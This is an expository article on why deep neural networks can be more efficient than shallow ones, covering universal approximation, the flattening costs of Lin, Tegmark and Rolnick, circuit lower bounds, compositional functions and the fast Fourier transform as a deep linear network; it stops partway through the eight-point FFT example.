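# Why depth helps neural networks: the cost of flattening and the comparison with the fast Fourier transform

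## What does it mean to flatten a deep network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients. Training sets the coefficients from examples so that the function can, for instance, turn the pixels of a photograph into the probability that the photograph shows a cat. The network computes its output in layers. The first layer works on the input, each later layer works on the results of the one before it, and the last layer produces the output. A deep network has many layers and a shallow one has few. Deep networks have brought large advances in speech recognition, image recognition and translation.

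Mathematicians proved in the late 1980s that a network with a single layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function if that layer is wide enough. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017) offered one explanation for why people still build deep networks, based as much on physics as on mathematics. They argued that the data people care about come from processes with many successive steps, and that undoing those steps calls for a layered computation. They also argued that flattening a network, which means combining its layers into fewer layers, can make it much larger, sometimes exponentially.

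### Neurons, synapses and layers

In a feedforward network, numbers flow only from input to output, and two operations alternate. One is an affine map: multiply the incoming list of numbers x by a matrix W of weights and add a list b of constants, the biases. The other is an activation function σ, a simple non-linear function that acts, in the usual case, on each number separately. Lin and colleagues write the whole network as

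f(x) = σₙ Aₙ ⋯ σ₂ A₂ σ₁ A₁ x, where Aᵢx = Wᵢx + bᵢ,

which one reads from right to left. The last activation is often missing, so that the output is a plain weighted sum. Common choices of σ are the logistic sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the ReLU, max(0, u), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero.

A neuron, or hidden unit, is a number that an activation function produces between the input and the output. The neurons of one stage form a hidden layer, and the layer's width is how many neurons it has. A synapse is a non-zero weight.

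A very small network shows all of these. It takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and computes whether exactly one of them is 1. One ReLU neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the output is their sum, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise. The network has one hidden layer of width 2, so two neurons, and six synapses, four from the inputs to the hidden layer and two from there to the output.

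Depth here means the number of hidden layers, so the network above has depth 1 and a single matrix has depth 0. Other authors count layers differently. *A Survey on Universal Approximation Theorems* (2024) counts the output as a layer, which would give the network above depth 2. Nye and Saxe (2018), in *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?*, call a single matrix a one-layer network.

### Universal approximation, and the missing number

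Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered sums of the form

G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_Nσ(y_N·x + θ_N),

where σ is any continuous function that tends to 0 on the far left and to 1 on the far right. Each term is one hidden neuron with its output weight, so G is a network of depth 1. He proved that for every continuous function f on the n-dimensional unit cube and every tolerance ε > 0, some such sum stays within ε of f everywhere on the cube. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, reached the same conclusion by another route. Chong (2020), in *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks*, gives one of the most general versions: a continuous activation function has this property if and only if it is not a polynomial.

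For a network with a single input, Halverson (2026) illustrates the reason in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*. A steep sigmoid is nearly a step, the difference of two steps is a bump, and enough bumps of the right heights can approximate any curve.

The theorem gives no bound on N. Cybenko's proof shows that if the sums could not approximate some continuous function, a certain non-zero measure would have to exist, which is impossible. Because the proof is by contradiction, it never constructs a network whose neurons could be counted. Hornik and colleagues wrote that their results "do not address the issue of how many units are needed". LeCun (2007) made the same point on a slide, arguing against the view that shallow methods suffice because they can learn anything.

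The required width can be enormous. According to *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the width needed to approximate an arbitrary function from a general class grows like ε^(−d/C), where ε is the error tolerance, d is the number of inputs and C is a constant that depends on the class. With d = 100 and C = 1, halving the tolerance multiplies the width by 2^100. Some functions need far fewer neurons. Chong shows that one hidden layer with (n+d)!/(n!d!) neurons can approximate any polynomial of degree d in n variables, however small the error. For a cubic in 100 variables, this is 176,851 neurons.

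A neuron count also means little if any activation function is allowed. *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature* (2024) points out that, for two or more inputs, no fixed number of neurons in a single hidden layer can approximate every continuous function. With two hidden layers, Cheng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity*, approximate every continuous function of d inputs to any accuracy ε with d + 1 hidden neurons. The first d neurons round the inputs to a grid, which identifies a cell. The last neuron looks up that cell's entry in a table of the function's values, which is stored as a single very large integer among the network's parameters. The number of bits in that integer grows like ε^(−d/α), where α measures the smoothness of the function. The network needs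 so few neurons because one parameter holds so much information, so comparing neuron counts is informative only for ordinary activation functions and weights of reasonable precision.

### Why most functions are out of reach at any depth

A counting argument shows that exponential size is unavoidable for typical functions. An input of n bits has 2^n possible values, and a function that returns one bit may assign 0 or 1 to each of them independently, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions. A description k bits long can distinguish at most 2^k functions, so a network that implements a typical function of n bits takes at least 2^n bits to describe. Lin and colleagues note that for n above 260, 2^n exceeds the number of atoms in the universe.

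The limit applies well before that point. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits, which is less than 2^44. So for most functions of 44 bits, no setting of those weights gives the correct output on every input.

The argument makes no assumption about layers, so it also applies to deep networks. A typical function doesn't gain much from depth anyway. Hornik and colleagues proved that one hidden layer of m neurons can exactly match arbitrary values at m distinct points, so 2^n neurons in a single layer are enough for any function of n bits. The flat network is then a lookup table, which is close to optimal for a function without any pattern. If deep networks have an advantage, it must be on special functions, and anyone arguing for depth needs a reason to think that those are the functions people want.

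### Three separate questions

Lin and colleagues distinguish between a network's expressibility (which functions it can represent), efficiency (how many neurons, weights or other resources it needs to approximate a given function) and learnability (how quickly it can learn good weights for that function). The universal approximation theorem answers the question of expressibility for networks with one hidden layer, but not the questions of efficiency or learnability. Hornik and colleagues recognized this in 1989, when they concluded that a network's failure in practice must be due to inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target.

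Lin and colleagues address only expressibility and efficiency. Even if a small deep network provably exists, training may never find it. Nye and Saxe tested that possibility.

### The two flattening costs

Let f be a network with several hidden layers. A flattened version of f is a network with fewer hidden layers, ℓ of them, that approximates f within an error ε. Write N_n for the number of hidden neurons in a network and N_s for the number of synapses. Lin and colleagues define the flattening costs of f as

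C_n(f, ℓ, ε) = min N_n(g) / N_n(f)

C_s(f, ℓ, ε) = min N_s(g) / N_s(f)

where the minimum runs over all flattened versions g with ℓ hidden layers and error at most ε. C_n is the factor by which the best possible flattening increases the neuron count, and C_s is the same factor for synapses. A proof that either cost exceeds 1 for some class of functions is a no-flattening theorem.

The parity function extends the earlier example to four bits by testing whether an odd number of them are 1. A natural deep network compares x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄, and then compares the two results. Its first hidden layer has four ReLU neurons with two incoming synapses each. Its second has two neurons with four incoming synapses each, and the output adds those two. The network has 6 neurons and 8 + 8 + 2 = 18 synapses in total.

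Now flatten it to one hidden layer. Parity depends only on the sum s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, and the expression

6 − max(0, 3s − 2) + 2·max(0, s − 2) − 2·max(0, 3 − s)

takes the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 for s = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. It is exact on all sixteen inputs, and it uses 3 neurons and 12 + 3 = 15 synapses. So C_n(f, 1, 0) is at most 3/6, and C_s(f, 1, 0) is at most 15/18. Flattening this network makes it smaller on both counts.

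These are upper bounds, since a smaller flat network may exist. One construction can lower the bound, but showing that a flattening cost is high requires proving that no small flat network will do. The cost also depends on the particular network f, not only on the function it computes. Waste in f increases the denominator, so it can explain a low cost but not a high one.

Any claim about flattening also has to state the permitted error, ε. For example, at ε = 1/2, a network needs no neurons or synapses to approximate parity, because always returning 1/2 is within 1/2 of the correct value on every input.

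### Linear networks

Without activation functions and biases, each layer is just a matrix, and such a linear network computes W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x. Multiplying these matrices together gives a single matrix, which is a network with no hidden layer that computes exactly the same function. For linear networks, C_n(f, 0, 0) is thus always zero and therefore uninteresting.

Flattening a linear network can, however, increase its synapse count. Suppose a linear network takes four readings, computes their average in one hidden neuron, and copies the average to four outputs. It has 4 + 4 = 8 synapses. The product of its two matrices is a four-by-four matrix with 1/4 in every position, so the flattened network has 16 synapses. Only one matrix represents a given linear map, so the minimum in the definition has a single candidate and the cost is exactly C_s(f, 0, 0) = 16/8 = 2.

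We count synapses because each one represents a multiplication the computer does whenever the network runs. The fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm in signal processing, is fast because it reduces the number of multiplications, and Lin and colleagues use it as their main linear example.

### Where the question came from

Before deep learning, theorists of computation asked the same question about circuits of logic gates (AND, OR and NOT), counting gates instead of neurons. Lupanov showed in 1961 that parity needs exponentially many gates if the circuit has only one level of gates below its output, as Furst, Saxe and Sipser recount in *Parity Circuits and the Polynomial Time Hierarchy* (1984). They and, independently, Miklós Ajtai then proved that no circuit of any fixed depth can compute parity with a number of gates polynomial in the number of bits. Hastad's *Almost Optimal Lower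 Bounds for Small Depth Circuits* (1986) brought the bound close to the best possible. It showed that with h levels of gates below the output, parity of n bits takes at least about 2^(c·n^(1/h)) gates, where c is a constant that depends on h. Hastad also proved what would later be called a no-flattening theorem for circuits. At every depth, there are functions that a circuit of linear size can compute but that need exponential size with one level fewer.

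Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, applied the idea to machine learning when most researchers worked with shallow methods. They gave parity and the fast Fourier transform as examples of computations that benefit from added layers. Parity is the weaker example for neural networks. The exponential bound holds for AND, OR and NOT gates, but a neuron adds up its inputs, and Bengio and LeCun themselves list a design in which n threshold neurons in one hidden layer compute the parity of n bits. Nye and Saxe nevertheless say that a shallow network needs about 2^n neurons to compute parity, which is true of logic circuits but not of threshold neurons. The Fourier example avoids this problem because a linear network involves no choice of gates and there is only one matrix to compare it with.

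## Why would real data call for computation in layers?

If deep networks have an advantage only on special functions, we need to explain why the functions people want are among them. Lin and colleagues look for the explanation in the processes that produce data. They argue first that these processes lead to functions a small network can compute, and then that the small network should have many layers.

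There are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale pictures with a million pixels and 256 brightness levels. An arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would need a table with one probability for each picture, yet networks with millions of weights classify them well. In general, a table for n inputs with v levels each has v^n entries, while the networks need only about v × n parameters, times some constant. For these pictures, v × n is 256 million.

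### Why small networks can be enough

Let x be the picture and y its label. By Bayes' theorem, the probability P(y|x) of a label given the picture is proportional to P(x|y)P(y), where P(x|y) is the probability that an animal of kind y yields the picture x, and P(y) is how common that kind is. Write H_y(x) = −ln P(x|y), which physicists call a Hamiltonian. Then

P(y|x) = e^(−H_y(x) + ln P(y)) / N(x),

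where N(x) makes the probabilities of all the labels add up to 1. Classification networks usually end with this very operation, the softmax, which exponentiates a list of numbers and divides by their sum. The rest of the network only has to compute H_y(x) for each label, so the puzzle comes down to how complicated H is.

The functions that describe physical systems are often simple. Lin and colleagues point out that the Hamiltonians physicists use are mostly polynomials of degree 2 to 4, with degree 4 for the standard model of particle physics. Bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, which arise when many small effects add together, correspond to polynomials of degree 2. A polynomial of fixed degree d in n variables has on the order of n^d coefficients, far fewer than v^n. Locality makes most of these coefficients zero, because things directly affect only their immediate surroundings and so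 distant variables aren't linked. Symmetry further reduces the number of independent coefficients, because if the same law holds everywhere, the coefficients at different places are equal.

Lin and colleagues give the example of a microphone that records n successive air pressures. A general polynomial of degree 2 in the n readings has (n+1)(n+2)/2 coefficients. If only neighbouring readings interact, they put the number at 2n. (Counting every term gives 3n: a constant, n linear terms, n squares and n − 1 products of neighbours.) If the statistics of the sound also stay the same over time, only 3 coefficients remain, one each for the linear terms, the squares and the products. The constant follows from the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. For a thousand readings, the number of coefficients falls from 501,501 to 2,000 or 3,000, and then to 3.

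These simplifications depend on what the instrument records. Lin and colleagues concede that discarding some of a simple system's variables, or observing only a complicated function of them, generally leaves a messy distribution. A photograph omits everything behind the front surfaces of a scene, so it isn't obvious that its Hamiltonian is a low-order polynomial in the pixels.

None of this requires depth either. In their construction, four neurons in a hidden layer can multiply two numbers, so one hidden layer of about 8n neurons is enough for a Hamiltonian with 2n products. An argument for many layers therefore needs another premise.

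### Data as the end of a chain

The premise is that data come from a sequence of simple steps. Lin and colleagues model this as a Markov chain y₀ → y₁ → … → yₙ, in which each stage depends, partly at random, on the stage just before it and on nothing earlier. The first stage, y₀, is what one wants to know, and the last, yₙ, is the data x. Let pᵢ be the list of probabilities of all the possible values of yᵢ, and let the matrix Mᵢ hold the probability of each value of yᵢ given each value of yᵢ₋₁. Then pᵢ = Mᵢpᵢ₋₁, and therefore

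pₙ = Mₙ ⋯ M₂M₁p₀.

This has the form of a deep linear network, but it acts on lists of probabilities, which are astronomically long when the stages are images.

One example comes from cosmology. A handful of numbers, such as the density of dark matter, determine how strongly the density of the early universe fluctuated at each scale. Those fluctuations determine the pattern of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from that time. Radio noise from our own galaxy adds to the pattern, and a satellite telescope then records mixtures of these signals along with its own electronic noise. For the Planck satellite, the five stages contain, in order, about 10, 10^4, 10^8, 10^9 and 10^12 numbers.

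The other example, which they describe as deliberately contrived, is a picture of a pet. A single bit determines whether the pet is a cat or a dog. Its colouring, body shape and posture are then chosen at random, with probabilities that depend on the bit. A computer renders these as a flat image, which is then randomly shifted and scaled and given a random background.

Each step can be described briefly, even if the result looks complicated. Lin and colleagues remark that the recipe for computing the probability of any given microwave map fits into a handful of journal articles and software packages. If small networks can carry out the individual steps, a stack of them can carry out the whole process. But classifying a picture means running the process backwards.

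### Undoing the chain one step at a time

Lin and colleagues prove that the backward problem also splits into steps. Their proof uses sufficient statistics. A sufficient statistic for y is a summary T(x) that keeps all the information in the data x about y, so that P(y|x) = P(y|T(x)). If someone tosses a coin a hundred times to find out whether it is biased, the number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the tosses adds no information about the bias. A minimal sufficient statistic is one that can be computed from every other sufficient statistic, so it contains no unnecessary information.

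Let Tᵢ be a minimal sufficient statistic of the data x for the stage yᵢ. The theorem is that Tᵢ can be computed from Tᵢ₊₁ alone. The proof takes four steps.

1. Given yᵢ₊₁, the data reveal nothing more about yᵢ, because the later stages arose from yᵢ₊₁ without any further reference to yᵢ. In symbols, P(yᵢ|yᵢ₊₁, x) = P(yᵢ|yᵢ₊₁).
2. Since yᵢ₊₁ is unknown, average over its possible values: P(yᵢ|x) = Σ P(yᵢ|yᵢ₊₁) P(yᵢ₊₁|x).
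3. The data enter the right-hand side only through P(yᵢ₊₁|x), which Tᵢ₊₁ determines. So Tᵢ₊₁ is sufficient for yᵢ too.
4. Tᵢ is minimal, so it can be computed from any sufficient statistic for yᵢ, and Tᵢ₊₁ is one. Hence Tᵢ = fᵢ(Tᵢ₊₁) for some function fᵢ.

Starting from the data and applying the theorem at every stage gives

P(y₀|x) = g(f₀(f₁(⋯ fₙ₋₁(x) ⋯))),

where g turns the last summary into probabilities. The ideal classifier is therefore a compositional function, with one function for each step of the process that made the data.

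A chain of two steps shows how this works. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, 90% of cats and 10% of dogs have pointed ears, and a blurry camera shows either kind of ear correctly 80% of the time. If a picture appears to show pointed ears, undoing the camera step gives a probability of 0.8 that the ears really are pointed. Undoing the anatomy step then gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 that the animal is a cat. The second calculation uses the 0.8 from the first and doesn't need the picture.

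The theorem doesn't limit how much computation the functions fᵢ require. The list of probabilities P(yᵢ|x) for all values of yᵢ is always a minimal sufficient statistic, and using it makes the second step of the proof a matrix multiplication. But if yᵢ is a megapixel image, the list has 256^1,000,000 entries. A usable network needs much shorter summaries that take little computation, and whether these exist depends on the process.

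Cosmological data can be analyzed in layers, if one accepts summaries that lose a little information. Lin and colleagues report that the methods for undoing the four steps of the Planck chain, starting from the raw readings, take numbers of operations that grow like n, n^(3/2), n² and n³, where n is the number of inputs to each method. Ignoring constant factors, making sky maps from 10^12 readings takes 10^12 operations, extracting the microwave background takes about 3 × 10^13, measuring its fluctuations takes 10^16, and estimating the parameters takes 10^12. The methods whose operation counts grow fastest are practical because they come late, when little data is left. Applying the cubic method directly to the raw readings would take 10^36 operations.

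### The dispute over renormalisation

Physicists use a technique called renormalisation to summarise a system in stages. In its simplest form, they replace each small block of a material with its average, work out the Hamiltonian for the averages, and repeat. Lin and colleagues apply it to a toy model of images whose Hamiltonian has coefficients y₀, y₁, y₂ and so on, where later coefficients describe finer detail. Averaging over blocks of b × b pixels multiplies yᵢ by b^(2−2i). With b = 1,000, y₁ stays the same and y₂ shrinks by a factor of a million, so only the first few coefficients matter for classifying images by their large-scale features.

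Mehta and Schwab (2014) had made a stronger claim in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*. They studied restricted Boltzmann machines, networks of visible and hidden binary units whose weights determine the energy, and hence the probability, of every joint setting of the units. Stacks of these machines were an early form of deep learning. They derived a formula that turns such a machine's energy function into a renormalisation step of a kind the physicist Leo Kadanoff had introduced, with the hidden units as the averaged variables.

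In the first version of their paper (August 2016), Lin and Tegmark gave a counterexample in which a transformation preserves the free energy, a single number that summarises a distribution, but not the distribution itself. Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, replied that Kadanoff's method imposes a stricter requirement, the trace condition, which the counterexample violates. They agreed that preserving the free energy is not enough, and admitted that a misprint in their own paper had presented the two requirements as equivalent.

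The reply answers the counterexample, but it doesn't address another objection from Lin and colleagues. Renormalisation makes sense only after someone has decided which features matter, usually the large-scale ones, so they regard it as closer to learning from labelled examples than to the unlabelled learning that Mehta and Schwab had in mind. The mapping also holds whatever form the energy function takes, as Mehta and Schwab note, so it can't show that trained layers average over larger and larger blocks. In *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2019) compared a single trained layer with a single renormalisation step and found important differences.

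### What a tree-shaped function costs

Mathematicians reached compositional functions by another route, without any physics. Hrushikesh Mhaskar and Tomaso Poggio assumed that the function itself is a tree, for instance

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁,x₂), h₂(x₃,x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅,x₆), h₄(x₇,x₈))),

and asked how many neurons it takes to approximate f within an error ε. Here each h has only two inputs. It also has smoothness m, which means that its derivatives up to order m are continuous and not too large.

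*Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2016) gives the results for smooth activation functions. If all we know about a function of n variables is its smoothness m, the width a single hidden layer needs to approximate it within error ε grows exponentially with n, as ε^(−n/m). No reasonable method of approximation can improve on that rate for the class as a whole. If the function is tree-shaped, a deep network with the same shape needs only about (n − 1)ε^(−2/m) units.

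The second result follows from the first. Each h is a function of two variables, so a small network with one hidden layer can approximate it with ε^(−2/m) neurons. A binary tree with n inputs has n − 1 such functions, and the deep network replaces each with a small network. Errors from the lower levels pass through the upper ones, but the bound on the derivatives limits how much an upper function can magnify them, so the total error remains a constant times ε. Mhaskar and Poggio (2019), in *Function approximation by deep networks*, call this the "good propagation of errors" and use it to extend results about shallow networks to deep ones.

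With n = 8, m = 1 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the shallow rate is 0.1^(−8), or 100 million neurons. The deep rate is 7 × 0.1^(−2), or 700 neurons in three hidden layers. The gap is narrower for smoother functions. With m = 4, the shallow network needs 100 neurons and the deep one about 22.

The figures 100 million and 700 refer to different sets of functions, so dividing one by the other does not give the cost of flattening. Rolnick and Tegmark (2017) observe in *The Power of Deeper Networks for Expressing Natural Functions* that the comparison is between deep networks and the best known upper bounds for shallow ones. Some smooth functions of eight variables do need about 100 million neurons in one layer, but a no-flattening theorem would still have to show that a tree-shaped function is among them. Not every tree-shaped function is, since the sum x₁ + … + x₈ is tree-shaped and needs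 almost no neurons at any depth.

Poggio and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that it "seems natural to assume" that shallow networks also need exponentially many neurons for compositional functions, and they cite examples where others have proved it. They add a theorem about functions of the form h₂(h₁(x₁, …, xₙ)), but its bounds don't show that shallow networks do worse. By the theorem, the worst-case error of a shallow network with N neurons is at least about 2^(−N/(n−1)), while that of a deep one is at most about N^(−4/n). For n = 8 and N = 700, these are 2^(−100) and 0.04, so the theorem allows the shallow network to be far more accurate than the deep one. Rolnick and Tegmark prove a lower bound on the number of neurons a shallow network needs to multiply n numbers.

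Poggio and colleagues also ran an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained networks with four hidden layers in which each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, as well as fully connected networks with one and with four hidden layers. The locally connected networks did much better than either kind of fully connected network. It made comparatively little difference whether each patch had its own weights or all patches shared one set, as in convolutional networks. So the four layers helped when their connections suited the images, which is the kind of match the theorem assumes.

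The theorem gives the physical argument less support than it seems to, because the theorem needs functions with few inputs, whereas each fᵢ in the chain of Lin and colleagues may use the whole of the summary before it. In a footnote, Poggio and colleagues state that their theorems "cannot be used to support" what Lin and Tegmark claim. They also object to calling images compositional, because a function of an image may be compositional or not, depending on the question asked about the image. They guess that people have come to ask questions that local computations can answer because their brains are limited to local wiring.

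### Are all practical functions compositional?

Poggio has since argued that no special premise about physics is necessary. A function of d variables is compositionally sparse if one can build it from polynomially many (in d) simpler functions, each with at most some fixed number of inputs. Poggio (2023), in *Foundations of Deep Learning*, claimed that a smooth function is compositionally sparse if and only if it is computable in polynomial time. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, proved one direction in general, that every function computable in polynomial time is compositionally sparse.

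*Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025), which lists the language model GPT-5 as a co-author, gives a version for inputs and outputs with a fixed number of bits. The proof starts from a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one step at a time. The tape can be drawn as a stack of rows, with a new row added on top for each step. A cell's contents depend only on a few neighbouring cells in the row below and on the machine's internal state, so logic gates with at most three inputs each can compute every row from the one below. Replacing each gate with a few neurons gives a neural network with size and depth polynomial in the number of bits.

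This covers practically everything anyone would want to compute, but it is weak evidence for depth. The network has at least one layer for each step of the program. A program that takes n² steps on n bits becomes a network with at least a million layers when n is a thousand, whereas a binary tree over a thousand inputs has ten levels. The proof also doesn't rule out a small shallow network for the same function. Parity is a counterexample to Poggio's claim that depth is a "mathematical necessity" for representing such functions efficiently, because a small one-layer network of threshold neurons can compute it. In the 2023 paper, Poggio noted that shallow ReLU networks can avoid exponential growth with the number of inputs, unless one also requires a procedure for constructing the network from values of the function.

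Danhofer and colleagues discuss two rival explanations of why high-dimensional problems are tractable. The data may lie near a low-dimensional surface in the space of possible inputs, or the output may depend on only a few weighted sums of the inputs. Neither explanation requires a hierarchy. In the second case, a single hidden layer can do well because the problem has only a few variables once the sums are known.

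### Does a layered process need a layered inverse?

None of this shows that a process that is easy to compute has an inverse that is easy to compute. Cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are quick to compute but have no fast method for recovering an input from the output. Cryptographers assume that such functions exist. Let y₀ be a random secret, and let a chain of simple steps compute a one-way function of it. By Poggio's argument, the whole function is compositionally sparse. The theorem on sufficient statistics still applies, so functions that undo the chain stage by stage exist, but no network of practical size can compute all of them, because such a network would recover the secret.

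The problem also arises in ordinary machine learning. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (2024) studies how to fill in an image from partial measurements using a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps. The proof constructs a distribution whose samples encode both a secret s and the value f(s). Filling in the rest of a sample from the part that encodes f(s) reveals s. A fast method that worked for every distribution could therefore invert any function, which is impossible if one-way functions exist.

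Lin and colleagues mention cryptography only as a source of random-looking data, which they distinguish from the data people care about. They also concede that the Markov chain may be an inefficient description. If a step depends on earlier history, one can always redefine the state to include it, so essentially any physical process counts as a Markov chain. Being a Markov chain therefore doesn't show that a process has few or simple steps, and the argument depends on processes such as the cosmological one, where people have found ways to undo each step with little computation.

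They also suggest that, in many cases, an efficient network needs at least about as many hidden layers as the chain has steps. Testing this requires a hierarchical process simple enough for proofs. Mossel (2016), in *Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models*, pointed out that for the hierarchical models available at the time, nobody had proved both that efficient learning is possible and that it requires depth. He proposed a model of evolution in which species inherit their features along a family tree. He proved that methods restricted to simple statistics of the labelled examples do no better than chance in some cases where an efficient method succeeds. He called the restricted methods shallow because of the statistics they use, and the result does not concern the number of layers in a network.

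In *Parallels Between Phase Transitions and Circuit Complexity?* (2019), Moitra, Mossel and Sandon studied the number of layers. In their model, the root of a tree gets a random label, and each node has k children. Each child copies its parent's label with probability θ and otherwise gets a random one. An observer sees only the labels at the bottom and has to guess the root's label. The natural method, belief propagation, works up the tree one level at a time, as the theorem on sufficient statistics suggests. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (2026) treats the bottom row of such a tree as a synthetic language and trains transformers, the networks behind current language models, on it.

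With two labels, the guess doesn't need that many layers. A majority vote over the bottom row beats chance whenever any method can. Moitra and colleagues show that if kθ² is large enough, circuits of threshold gates, which resemble neurons, can come arbitrarily close to the best possible guess for large trees, using a number of layers that doesn't depend on the tree's height. The circuit takes majority votes within subtrees to estimate the labels some way below the root. It then runs belief propagation on only the top levels, which works because belief propagation tolerates errors in those estimates.

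With sixteen labels, depth can be essential. Moitra and colleagues construct a process in which an observer can guess the root's label correctly at least 99.9% of the time, but even beating chance is as hard as any problem that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. Counting labels doesn't help, because the information lies in how the labels combine, level by level, like the factors of a long product in which the order matters. Unless threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can do everything that circuits of logarithmic depth can, the number of layers has to grow with the height of the tree. Whether a hierarchy in the data calls for a deep network therefore depends on the details of the steps.

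Inverting a process can also take more layers than the process has steps. Moitra and colleagues recall an example from the 1980s. The process starts with random bits r₁, …, rₙ and outputs r₁, then whether each bit differs from the next, and finally rₙ. A single layer of gates with at most two inputs each can produce all of these outputs. The last output is the parity of all the others, so predicting it from them is hard for shallow logic circuits, though not for threshold neurons.

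## How is the fast Fourier transform a deep network?

The discrete Fourier transform (DFT), a linear map used throughout signal processing, allows an exact count of what depth saves, unlike the hierarchical processes above. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) computes the DFT as a product of sparse matrices, so it is a deep linear network. Multiplying the matrices together flattens the network. Lin and colleagues credit this observation to Bengio and LeCun and present it as a no-flattening theorem for linear networks.

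### The transform as one dense matrix

The DFT takes n samples x₀, …, xₙ₋₁ of a signal, such as air pressures from a microphone, and returns n numbers that describe how much of each frequency the signal contains:

X_k = x₀ + x₁ω^k + x₂ω^(2k) + … + xₙ₋₁ω^((n−1)k), for k = 0, 1, …, n − 1.

In this formula ω = cos(2π/n) − i·sin(2π/n), where i is the square root of −1. It is an nth root of unity (ωⁿ = 1), and its powers are n evenly spaced points on the circle of radius 1 in the complex plane. As j runs through the samples, ω^(jk) goes round the circle k times, so X_k is large when the signal contains a wave that completes k cycles in n samples.

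The matrix of the DFT, F_n, has ω^(jk) in row k and column j, counting both from zero. For n = 4, ω is −i and the matrix is

```
        1    1    1    1
F₄  =   1   −i   −1    i
        1   −1    1   −1
        1    i   −1   −i
```

A wave that completes one cycle in four samples, (1, 0, −1, 0), gives the output (0, 2, 0, 2). Counting from 0, the 2 in position 1 represents the single cycle, and the 2 in position 3 is its mirror image, which appears whenever the samples are real numbers.

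As a linear network, F_n has n inputs, n outputs and no hidden layer. Its weights are powers of ω, which all have absolute value 1, so no weight is zero and the network has n² synapses. *Analog fast Fourier transforms for scalable and efficient signal processing* (Xiao, Feinberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that 5G wireless devices must handle transforms of up to 4,096 points. At that size, the network has 16.8 million synapses.

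These weights are complex numbers, and one complex multiplication takes up to four real ones. This changes the counts by at most a constant factor, so the counts below are of complex weights. Networks with real weights can have the same structure. In *On the Real Part of Butterfly Factorizations, with Application to Fast Transforms*, Chaumette, Gribonval and Riccietti (2026) write real-valued relatives of the DFT, such as the discrete cosine transform, as products of sparse real matrices. They replace each complex factor with a larger real matrix, built from its real and imaginary parts as blocks, and then reorder the rows and columns. They want real factors because graphics processors have no low-precision formats for complex numbers.

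### The even-odd split

Suppose that n is a power of 2. The FFT follows from three steps of algebra.

1. Separate the samples with even positions from those with odd positions, and take a common factor ω^k out of the odd terms:
 X_k = Σ x₂ₘω^(2mk) + ω^k Σ x₂ₘ₊₁ω^(2mk), where m runs from 0 to n/2 − 1.
2. Since ω² is a root of unity for n/2, each sum is a DFT of half the size. Call the first E_k and the second O_k. Then X_k = E_k + ω^k O_k.
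3. Replace k by k + n/2. The two sums don't change, because ω^(2m·n/2) = ω^(mn) = 1. The factor in front of the second sum changes sign, because ω^(n/2) = −1. So X_(k+n/2) = E_k − ω^k O_k.

The last two formulas compute two outputs from one pair of numbers, E_k and O_k. Engineers call this step a butterfly, after the crossed lines in its wiring diagram. The number ω^k, called a twiddle factor, corrects for the delay of one time step between each even sample and the odd sample that follows it.

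The two half-size DFTs split in the same way, and so on down to single samples, whose DFT is the sample itself. In matrix form, as Dao, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fast Algorithms for Linear Transforms Using Butterfly Factorizations*, write it, one split is

F_n = B_n · diag(F_(n/2), F_(n/2)) · P_n.

P_n sorts the samples into even and odd. The middle matrix applies a half-size DFT to each group and has zeros everywhere else. B_n performs the butterflies and has two non-zero entries in each row. For n = 4 the half-size DFTs are just a sum and a difference, and the sorting can be merged into them:

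```
        1    0    1    0          1    0    1    0
F₄  =   0    1    0   −i     ×    1    0   −1    0
        1    0   −1    0          0    1    0    1
        0    1    0    i          0    1    0   −1
```

The right-hand matrix acts first. It computes x₀ + x₂, x₀ − x₂, x₁ + x₃ and x₁ − x₃, the values of the four neurons in a hidden layer. For the wave (1, 0, −1, 0), these values are 0, 2, 0 and 0, and the left-hand matrix turns them into (0, 2, 0, 2), as before. In general, a product of k matrices is a linear network with k − 1 hidden layers.

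For n = 8 there are three factors and two hidden layers.

- The first factor takes the sum and the difference of x₀ and x₄, of x₂ and x₆, of x₁ and x₅, and of x₃ and x₇.
- The second combines the first two pairs into the DFT of the four even samples, and the other two pairs into the DFT of the four odd samples. Its twiddle factors are 1 and −i.
- The third combines those two DFTs into the eight outputs, with twiddle factors 1, (1 − i)/√2, −i and (−1 − i)/√2.

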